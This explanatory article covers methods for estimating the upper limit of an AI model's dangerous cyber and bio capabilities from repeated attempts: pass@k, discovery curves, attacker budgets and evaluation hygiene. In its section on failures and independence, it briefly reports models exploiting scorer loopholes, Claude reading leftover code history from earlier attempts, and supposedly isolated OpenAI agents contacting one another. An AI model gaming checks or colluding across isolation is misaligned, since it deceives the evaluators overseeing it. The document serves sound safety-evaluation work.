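# Estimating the ceiling of a model's dangerous capabilities from repeated sampling

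## Discovery curves and why evaluators extrapolate them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has capabilities that people could misuse to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a pathogen. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model's release. The results matter because developers often promise in their safety policies to stop deploying a model if a capability of concern emerges before the safeguards for it are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Developers also commonly promise in these policies to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

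It is easy to underestimate a model, because its output involves chance and it can fail a task on one try and solve it on the next. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models, with safeguards switched off, had to break into a simulated company network that had no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve failures would have been much less conclusive than these 12 successes. A model with a 1% chance of success on each run will fail all 12 about 89% of the time, but someone who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to get in.

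An evaluator has a small number of attempts and wants to know what the model would achieve with many more. An attempt is one run of the model on a task from a fresh start. Its probability of success, p, depends on the setup, which is everything the evaluator holds fixed: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the limits on each attempt and the scoring method. A discovery curve plots what the model has achieved against the number of attempts. Extrapolating that curve is one way to estimate the model's ceiling, which is the most it would achieve within a stated budget and range of setups.

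### The evaluator's budget and the attacker's

The attempt counts that developers publish are low. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies disclosed about testing their leading models. Anthropic reported results for five attempts per question on a virology test, OpenAI for twelve attempts on hacking challenges, and Google for 10 to 50 attempts on its cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of comparable methods at the other five. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic gave each model five attempts per crash, 250 in all, when it tested in 2026 whether its models could turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks.

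A single attempt is cheap, but running thousands on every task is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt at a hacking task, even with a generous limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At that price, a dozen attempts on each of 100 tasks cost $12,000, while 10,000 attempts on each cost $10 million, and the evaluator has to pay again for the next model. Evaluators also have limited time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for designing, running and analysing most evaluations.

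An attacker needs only one target, and the same 10,000 attempts on a single task would cost about $100,000. As a real search to compare with this estimate, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of Anthropic's model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the worst flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so the cost of finding that flaw is better estimated as closer to the cost of the whole search.

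The EU code offers only a rough guide to how much a serious attacker might spend on misuse. It describes a non-state group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation, but it defines that group for a different purpose (protecting the model itself from threats such as theft). At OpenBSD prices, €1 million would buy something like 50,000 runs. The price per run also tends to fall after the evaluation, so the number of runs an attacker can afford grows after the evaluator's result is fixed.

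The gap matters even without a determined attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of ordinary requests. Here the large number of samples comes from all users combined, without anyone planning it.

Under the EU code, developers should match the elicitation that relevant misuse actors could manage. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, whether through more attempts, longer attempts, better tools, better prompts or further training. AISI lists avoiding underestimates of a model's capabilities as one of the main benefits of elicitation. An evaluator who can't make as many attempts as an attacker could has to estimate how much more the attacker would elicit.

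Extra compute sometimes makes little difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results on seven benchmarks run with increasing amounts of compute. The usual compute budgets left a meaningful amount of performance unrealised in mathematics, cybersecurity and a broad academic exam, but much less in health questions and software engineering. Evaluators therefore first check whether the curve has flattened. If it is still rising when testing stops, the score is only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it. In April 2026, for example, Claude Mythos Preview's results on simulated networks were still improving when AISI's tests reached their limit of 100 million tokens. AISI is now developing ways to forecast results at high compute from runs that use less.

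Those AISI curves mostly show the effect of lengthening an attempt, whereas a discovery curve shows the effect of making more attempts at a fixed maximum length. An attacker can increase both the length and the number of attempts.

### Two kinds of curve and one formula

Evaluators use two kinds of discovery curve. For a fixed list of tasks, such as 100 hacking challenges, the curve shows the share of tasks the model has solved at least once, plotted against the number of attempts at each task. Its height at k attempts is called pass@k. In an open-ended search, evaluators give the model a program and tell it to look for security flaws. The curve then shows the number of distinct findings so far, where a finding is a verified result such as a single flaw.

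The same formula describes both. Suppose that one attempt has probability p of solving a task. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Now let each task, or each flaw waiting in the program, have its own probability pᵢ, and add up the chances:

$$\text{expected findings after } n \text{ attempts} = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

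Adding is valid even if a single attempt can reveal several flaws or two flaws tend to appear together, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Böhme and Falk (2020) use the same expression for software testing in *Fuzzing*. For a fixed list of tasks, setting n to k and dividing by the number of tasks gives pass@k, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues define it in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

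The curve for a fixed task list takes more runs to produce than the curve for an open-ended search, but the evaluator knows how many tasks there are. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks take 1,000 runs, while ten attempts in an open-ended search take only ten, since every run has some chance of finding every flaw. A model that has solved 60 of the 100 tasks has at most 40 left to solve, but a model that has found 60 flaws in a program may have found nearly all of them or hardly any, because the total number of flaws, and so the number of terms in the sum, is unknown.

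The formula also assumes that pᵢ stays the same from one attempt to the next and that no attempt learns from another. Kazdan and colleagues say their method excludes, for example, a model that repairs its code after seeing why the last version failed. Real searches also depart from the assumption in smaller ways. In the OpenBSD search, Carlini and colleagues pointed each run at a different file so that the runs would not keep finding the same flaw, and they started with the files the model had ranked as most promising. A flaw's chance of being found therefore varied from run to run. If the ranking was at all accurate, the early runs were also more likely to find flaws than the later ones, so extrapolating from the first few hundred would have overestimated what the rest would find.

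### Four findings and a possible fifth

To see how the curve behaves, suppose a program has four flaws, which a single attempt finds with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives the probability that each flaw has been found at least once, and the expected number of distinct flaws found, which is the sum across the row.

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Expected findings |
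|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 3.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97 of a finding, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.90. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.37, because few flaws remain to be found. The steady rise before that comes from the spacing of the flaws' probabilities. A flaw with probability p usually turns up around attempt 1/p, so if each flaw is about ten times less likely than the one before, each tenfold increase in attempts finds about one more.

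An evaluator who stops at 1,000 attempts can't tell where the discovery curve will level off. If the program had a fifth flaw with probability 0.0001, the expected count after 1,000 attempts would rise only from 3.63 to 3.73. About nine times out of ten, the fifth flaw would not have appeared, and the record would be identical to that of a four-flaw program. After 100,000 attempts, the expected counts would be about five and four. If the program instead had a thousand extra flaws, each with a probability of one in ten million, they would also add only 0.1 to the expected count after 1,000 attempts, but they would add about 630 after ten million.

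For an attacker who needs one particular flaw, the chance of finding it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as long as success remains unlikely. The hardest of the four flaws in the table has a 1% chance of turning up within 10 attempts and a 9.5% chance within 100, even though the total count rises by only about one over that range. Extra attempts help less if the attacker wants a growing stock of new flaws, because each new one takes more attempts to find than the last.

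Böhme and Falk found both patterns in fuzzing, which means feeding a program many randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Their data covered almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. In one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, the number of vulnerabilities found rose by about the same amount each time the number of machines doubled. Finding the same vulnerabilities again in half the time took only twice as many machines. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the time stamps in ordinary fuzzing records, rather than by running more machines. This assumes that twice as many machines do the same work in half the time, with nothing lost in coordination, so their estimates of the machines needed are a lower bound.

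They also work through a case that closely resembles the evaluator's. Suppose Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five more critical ones. An attacker then runs the same software on 250 million machines. By their rule, the attacker should find at most five unknown critical flaws, because this hundredfold increase in machines should yield no more than the defender's last one did.

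This rule of thumb is useful, but it depends on the curve keeping its slope, and some of Böhme and Falk's own curves did not. For Wireshark, a network-analysis program, going from eight machines to 64 added no code coverage (the amount of the program that the inputs reach). For libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, coverage suddenly rose. When they extended that run to three months, they found two straight stretches with different slopes, so a line fitted to the first would not have predicted the second.

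### Where the tools come from

The statistics are older than the AI models. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. While breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before. Good published the approach in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited Turing. Ecologists built a family of species estimators on such ideas. Efron and Thisted (1976) asked a similar question about the vocabulary of Shakespeare, whose works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more and said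 that no upper bound was possible.

Software engineers faced a similar problem. From the 1970s, they fitted growth models to the failures logged during testing to predict how many more would occur. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) later connected testing to ecology by treating it as the discovery of species. The pass@k measure came from code-generation benchmarks, where a model can write many programs for one problem and automatic tests identify any that work. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) traces the recent work on extrapolating it. In 2024, Brown and colleagues fitted power laws to pass@k over large numbers of attempts. The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape of such curves by the number of very hard problems in a benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues proposed a different way to fit the curves that same year, and tested it on both ordinary problem-solving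 and attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

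## Deciding which ceiling to estimate

These tools estimate different things, and people could call any of the results a model's ceiling. After one model makes 100 attempts on the program with four flaws, the chance that it has found the rarest flaw is 9.5%, and the expected number of distinct findings is 2.73. With unlimited attempts, the discovery curve would level off at four, its asymptote. The discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt finds something new, is about 0.5%. A fifth quantity, the best result over a range of setups, is missing from this record because every attempt used the same setup.

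### Five quantities and the decisions they serve

| Quantity | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Chance of success on one task within k attempts | Whether a particular target is safe from an attacker with a known budget |
| Distinct findings within a budget | How many flaws software maintainers should prepare to patch |
| Asymptote under one setup | Whether defenders could ever fix everything this setup would find |
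| Discovery probability | When to stop a search |
| Best result within a budget, over a range of setups | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards |

The discovery probability is easy to misread because it can be low while flaws remain. After the first 100 attempts on the four-flaw program, only about one attempt in 220 would find anything new, but on average 1.27 flaws are still unfound. A tester might reasonably stop there, and an attacker with a bigger budget could then find the remaining flaws.

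The number of distinct successes within a budget also depends on how the attacker divides the attempts. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare two ways of working through a large pool of problems. The first stays on each problem until the model solves it, which can use up the whole budget on one hard problem. The second makes one attempt at each problem, then repeats with the unsolved ones. They prove that no way of dividing independent attempts solves more problems than the second for the same budget. If the failure rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of attempts, ten times the budget solves only about three times as many problems under the first method, but about ten times as many under the second, as long as the pool doesn't run low. An evaluator who gives every task the same number of attempts is measuring pass@k, but an attacker who will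 take any target can get more successes from the same budget.

A release decision depends on the last row of the table, because attackers choose their own setup. Evaluators can test only a few setups, so they estimate one of the first two quantities under the best setup they have and then allow for better setups.

### Why a ceiling needs a budget

The estimate needs a budget because a language model given unlimited attempts could do nearly anything. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step a function called softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, every text that the generation rules allow therefore has some chance of appearing, including a working exploit. For any p above zero, pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, approaches 100% as k grows, for the best and worst models alike.

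A model's chance of producing a particular exploit can be far too small to matter. If the exploit is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a 1% probability, the chance of producing that text in one attempt is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

When answers are short, though, guessing works within a realistic number of attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose test set contained only 30 different answers. The model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts. Picking at random from the 30 answers would give a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts.

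Some sampling settings make certain texts impossible. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, and a limit on length rules out any success that needs a longer attempt. The ceiling for unlimited attempts then depends on these cut-offs, which have little to do with the model's skill. An evaluator also couldn't check which tasks are impossible, because, as Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths*, a finite number of attempts can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

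The asymptote of an open-ended search has the same weakness, because it includes flaws that would take a billion attempts to find. For most decisions, it is better to estimate how many flaws would be found in a large but stated number of attempts.

### Whether the user can recognise a success

Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. An attacker can run a candidate exploit against a private copy of the software and see at once whether it works. Someone with 1,000 candidate protocols, only one of them correct, would have to test them in the lab, and each test might take weeks. The relevant k for that person is the number of protocols they can test, regardless of how many the model can write.

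Many checks fall between these cases, because they catch some wrong answers and let others through. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and another 4% are wrong but pass the user's check. Then only one in five answers that pass is correct, and more attempts won't improve that ratio.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They accepted any program that passed a short set of tests, then used a much longer set to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short set but failed the long one. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives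 under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where correct answers can come from faulty reasoning. The gap between automatic and manual marking persisted as the number of samples grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

Evaluators can overlook this problem because they usually have an answer key. If an evaluator marks 1,000 protocols against the key and finds one correct, the model has passed at k = 1,000, but a novice without the key gains very little. For tasks like this, it is more useful to know how reliably the model succeeds. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the model's success probability is at least τ. They also show how it relates to pass@k, writing G(τ) for Cover@τ:

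$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels, and the weight shifts towards reliabilities near zero as k grows. At k = 1,000, more than 99% of the weight falls on reliabilities below 0.5%. Pass@1,000 therefore suits an attacker who can test exploits with little effort, but it gives almost no information about what a novice could get from one or two answers.

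### The dispute over pass@k as a boundary

Some researchers treat pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a paper that started a long argument. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In the kind they studied, the model practises on problems that a program can mark, and training makes its successful outputs more likely.

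If training of this kind only brings out what is already in the base model (the model before that training), then evaluators could sample the base model heavily to get an upper limit on what such training could elicit.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and image problems, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The starting models for the programming and image problems had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps raised its pass@1 on a set of hard mathematics problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Training the same model with a different algorithm gave a pass@256 of 69.7%, slightly above the base model's. On 30 problems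 from a 2024 mathematics competition, another trained model solved 19 at least once and its base model solved 23, including all of those 19.

A base model might reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one valid line of reasoning. They found the same crossing in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

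Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale by having another language model judge it. When they counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024 on two competition sets. The effect was less clear on two easier sets, and on a third, with many physics problems, training didn't improve results. The judging model could also make mistakes, although they ran it several times on each answer. Lucky guessing therefore seems to explain part of the crossing in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

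Long tasks raise a different problem. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task about once in three attempts. An evaluator would probably never see the base model succeed, though one could still say it had the ability all along. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on these grounds that reliably combining old skills amounts to a new capability.

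Later experiments on multi-step tasks mostly support this view:

- Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented programming puzzles in a new syntax. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help, because there were no successes to reinforce. When the researchers first gave credit for passing some of the tests and then switched to pass-or-fail, the model eventually solved all 100.
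- Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the base model 77. This is weak evidence by itself, since it comes from five questions gained and one lost.
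- Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained models stayed ahead as attempts increased on four interactive benchmarks. The base model found the trained model's individual actions plausible, but was very unlikely to produce a whole successful run. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers allowed only a few turns per attempt.

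The loss at large k is also real in some models. Wu and colleagues used up to 16,384 attempts per question and found that one trained 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 175 questions that its base model could solve and gained 48. A 14-billion-parameter model changed much less, losing 23 questions and gaining 16 out of 2,950. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems whose correct answers are rare but reachable. Training can settle on a common wrong answer before the model has sampled the right one.

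Much of the disagreement goes away once each side states its k. On short mathematics problems, base models often catch up with their trained versions within hundreds or thousands of attempts. On the longer tasks they mostly didn't within the budgets that researchers tried, and nobody knows whether they would with a million attempts. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to the largest models. They do show that heavy sampling from a base model doesn't give a safe upper limit on what training could elicit. Testing only the trained version isn't safe either if the developer also releases the base model, because an attacker with enough attempts might get more from the base model.

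### Turning an attacker's money into attempts

The attacker's budget usually starts as a sum of money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one of the company's hacking challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. In another, the success rate was 4.16% and a run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either price, even though both success rates look low. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses much the same measure to compare models, and reports that common ways of spending more compute on an answer usually raise the cost per correct answer.

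Someone who spends $965, the average cost per success on the second challenge, can make 24 attempts and has about a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 71 attempts, or about $2,850. The average may also be a rough estimate. If the 4.16% success rate came from one success in 24 runs, which would give that percentage, a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

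An attacker may also pay less than the evaluator did. The successful runs in the second challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue to the limit. Stopping unpromising runs earlier would lower the cost per success, provided it didn't cut off many runs that would have succeeded.

Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely capability threshold, though it asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. "Threshold" is too strong a word for small samples, which can easily miss a 1% success rate.

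To turn money into attempts, let B be the attacker's budget, F the fixed cost of tools and preparation, c the cost of an attempt and v the cost of checking its result:

$$k = \frac{B-F}{c+v}$$

Suppose an attacker has $20,000, pays $3.81 per attempt, and has no fixed costs or costs for checking results. The attacker can afford 5,249 attempts, enough for a 95% chance of success on a task where each attempt has about a 1 in 1,750 chance of succeeding. An evaluator who makes 60 attempts at the same task will see no success about 97% of the time. If the price per attempt fell tenfold, which Irregular suggests could happen within a year, the attacker could afford about 52,000 attempts.

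An attacker who doesn't care which target they break can expect to break more with the same money. Split among 20 equally hard targets, the $20,000 buys 262 attempts at each. The chance of breaking any particular target drops to 14%, but the chance of breaking at least one is still 95%, and the attacker can expect to break 2.8 of them. But if checking each result costs $1,500 in laboratory work, the $20,000 covers only 13 attempts in total.

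The formula also assumes that the attacker loses only money when an attempt fails. Irregular expects this to hold for attackers who try many systems and can retry after a failure. But when a state-backed group attacks one well-defended live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and close the route, so k may be only two or three, whatever the group's budget.

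## Running the attempts and reading them directly

After estimating how many attempts the attacker's budget would buy, the evaluator runs as many as the evaluation's own budget allows. The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, p. Neither condition holds automatically, so the evaluator has to design the runs to meet both and then check that they did.

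### Fixing the setup

The rule for extracting the final answer from the model's output is easy to overlook, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* lists it among the things to hold fixed. Hardware limits are also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit on memory and processing power than under the strictest limits. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes, and scores barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. An attacker can rent a bigger machine, so an evaluator who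 wants to estimate the ceiling should set generous limits.

The best settings can also depend on k. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature for one small model was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and variety helps pass@k because only one attempt has to work. An evaluator who tunes the setup for pass@1 and then extrapolates to 1,000 attempts will probably underestimate what an attacker could achieve by tuning it for 1,000.

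The evaluator records the chosen settings and keeps them fixed. If something important has to change, later attempts go in a new record. For example, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened its controls on internet access and reassessed the design of its test environments after an incident. Failures from before and after such a change shouldn't be added together.

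Smaller changes don't always require new attempts. Terminal-Bench's sensible rule is to rerun the attempts if the task, prompt, tools or resources change, rescore the stored results if only the scorer changes, and do neither if only something like documentation changes.

Test conditions can change unintentionally. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service that runs the model, though it didn't measure the effect. It's better to spread each task's attempts over several days than to finish one task per day, so that a bad day doesn't make a single task look harder than it is.

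### Keeping one row per attempt

The record should have one row for every attempt, with the task, start time, machine, compute used, how the attempt ended and the score. Totals alone don't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and succeeds ten times in all. If each task had five successes, the model would very likely solve both within five attempts, but if all ten came on one task, it would solve only that one.

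In an open-ended search, each row lists everything the attempt found, including findings that earlier attempts had already made. Security teams usually close repeat reports as duplicates, which makes sense for fixing software but discards information the evaluator needs, because the methods for estimating how many flaws remain unseen depend on how many attempts found each flaw. The order of the attempts also matters, because it lets the evaluator forecast the second half of the record from the first and check how accurate the forecast was.

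### Deciding what counts as a finding

Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, so the evaluator has to verify each one. For a crash, this means running the input that supposedly causes it on a clean copy of the program, on a machine the model had no access to. Other flaws, such as a way around a login check, may need a person to confirm them. Verifying only the serious-looking reports isn't enough, because false reports tend to differ from one another and so inflate the number of findings that appear only once. Estimates of the unseen flaws are very sensitive to that number. If verifying everything isn't practical, the evaluator can check a random sample and report what share of it was real.

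The evaluator also needs a rule for when two findings count as the same. Suppose a program never checks the width stated in an image file, and this one mistake can crash it in three places. The program also has an old decoder with two unrelated mistakes, each of which causes its own crash, and the maintainers fix both by deleting the decoder. The evaluator would count five findings by crash, three by root cause, and two by fix.

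Counting by fix suits maintainers who want to know how many patches to prepare. Counting by root cause is closer to what an attacker cares about, because each separate mistake may offer a separate way in. Counting by crash is the easiest to automate, but it counts some flaws more than once and can merge unrelated flaws that crash the program in the same shared function.

To test whether two findings share a fix, the evaluator can patch one and check whether the input that triggers the other still works. The result can depend on which flaw the evaluator patches first, so the rule should specify whether a match in one direction is enough.

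Evaluators have to settle all of this, including the rule for when two findings count as the same, before the search starts. Splitting findings keeps the discovery curve rising and merging them flattens it, so an evaluator who chooses the rule afterwards can choose one that gives the ceiling estimate they want. Ideally, the person who matches the findings hasn't seen the curve.

### Failures that have nothing to do with ability

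A refusal counts as a failure in the score, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. AISI therefore runs its cyber tests without the providers' classifiers that detect and block hacking requests. The model itself may still refuse, so the evaluator should mark refusals separately and, if there are many, change the setup to reduce them. Deleting the refused attempts is risky, because if the model tends to refuse when it is close to succeeding, the remaining attempts will be its less promising ones.

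Time and token limits can also hide what a model can do, so the evaluator should mark every attempt that ran out of either. If many failures ended that way, a longer limit may matter more than extra attempts. Terminal-Bench now gives every task eight hours, and the leading models rarely reach that limit.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a leading model fails all 100 of 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes the scorer, to prove that the task is solvable.

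That advice needs some care in dangerous-capability tests, where evaluators often choose tasks because they expect current models to fail. Dropping every task with no successes would remove the hardest ones and raise pass@k. Evaluators should drop a task only if they find a fault in it, such as a reference solution that doesn't work.

Scorers can reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive set of tools, the model scored 95%. Scorers can also pass a model that exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. On hard tasks, every successful transcript is worth reading, because one false success among 300 attempts changes the estimate a great deal.

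### Checking that attempts are independent

Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment. Leftover files can help later attempts, and a shared machine that runs out of memory can make many attempts fail together. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by earlier attempts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another.

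Some evaluation software has an easily overlooked cache that stores a model's replies and returns the stored reply when it sees an identical request. If the cache is left on, 300 attempts could be 300 copies of one attempt. The evaluator can catch this by searching for identical transcripts, which are suspicious even at temperature zero, where the model is supposed to pick the most likely token every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores varied from run to run even at that setting.

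To look for leaks between attempts, the evaluator can put a different random string in each attempt's files and search all the other transcripts for it. Faults that affect a whole machine or day make successes cluster. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, ten on each of ten machines, and succeeds 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes per machine should average 2, with a variance of about 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the actual numbers are 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 6, 0, 1, 5 and 0, the squared differences from 2 add up to 72, and dividing by 1.6 gives 45. For independent attempts this ratio averages about 9 and exceeds 17 only about one time in 20, so the machines almost certainly differ in some way that affects success.

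This check can't work on a task with no successes. The evaluator can instead compare how far the attempts got, for example whether all the attempts on one machine stopped at the same step. Some attackers will deliberately use earlier attempts to guide later ones, and evaluating that kind of search requires other methods.

### Estimating pass@k from the record

For budgets no larger than the number of attempts made, the evaluator can estimate pass@k without assuming anything about how difficulty varies between tasks. Chen and colleagues give the standard estimator. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

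$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n in the record, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Subtracting the fraction from one gives the estimate, which is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten attempts at a task, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each task and averages the results. If the model has no successes in ten attempts at a second task and five in ten at a third, the estimates for those tasks are 0% and 99.6%, and pass@5 for the set is about 59%.

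The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any given group of five attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)⁵ chance of including a success, and averaging over all groups of five doesn't change that expected value.

Putting the observed success rate, 20% in the example, straight into the formula gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The bias is downward and can be large. If p is 10% and the model makes ten attempts, the true pass@10 is 65%, but the shortcut gives 49% on average. Much of the gap comes from the records with no successes, where the shortcut treats p as zero.

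The unbiased estimator requires the number of attempts to be fixed in advance. If the evaluator stops at the first success, the estimate for a task with a 1% success probability will average about 4.7%, because a lucky early success ends sampling before further failures can lower the estimate. Kazdan and colleagues give harder tasks more attempts, but they fit a statistical model to the results instead of using this estimator.

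When k is larger than n, the record contains no group of k attempts, so the formula divides by zero. No other estimate calculated from c alone can be unbiased in this case either. The average value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true pass@k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p.

The estimate also gets noisier as k approaches n. At k = n, it is 100% for a task with any success and 0% for a task with none. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k only up to k = 100, where a task with a single success still gets an estimate of 50%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but with only one attempt per task, even pass@1 is a rough estimate. It varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points between the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared.

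### Tasks with no successes

When every attempt at a task has failed, the direct estimate is 0% for every k up to n, even if the model would occasionally succeed. In an example from *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), 299 attempts at a task with a success probability of 0.5% all fail about 22% of the time.

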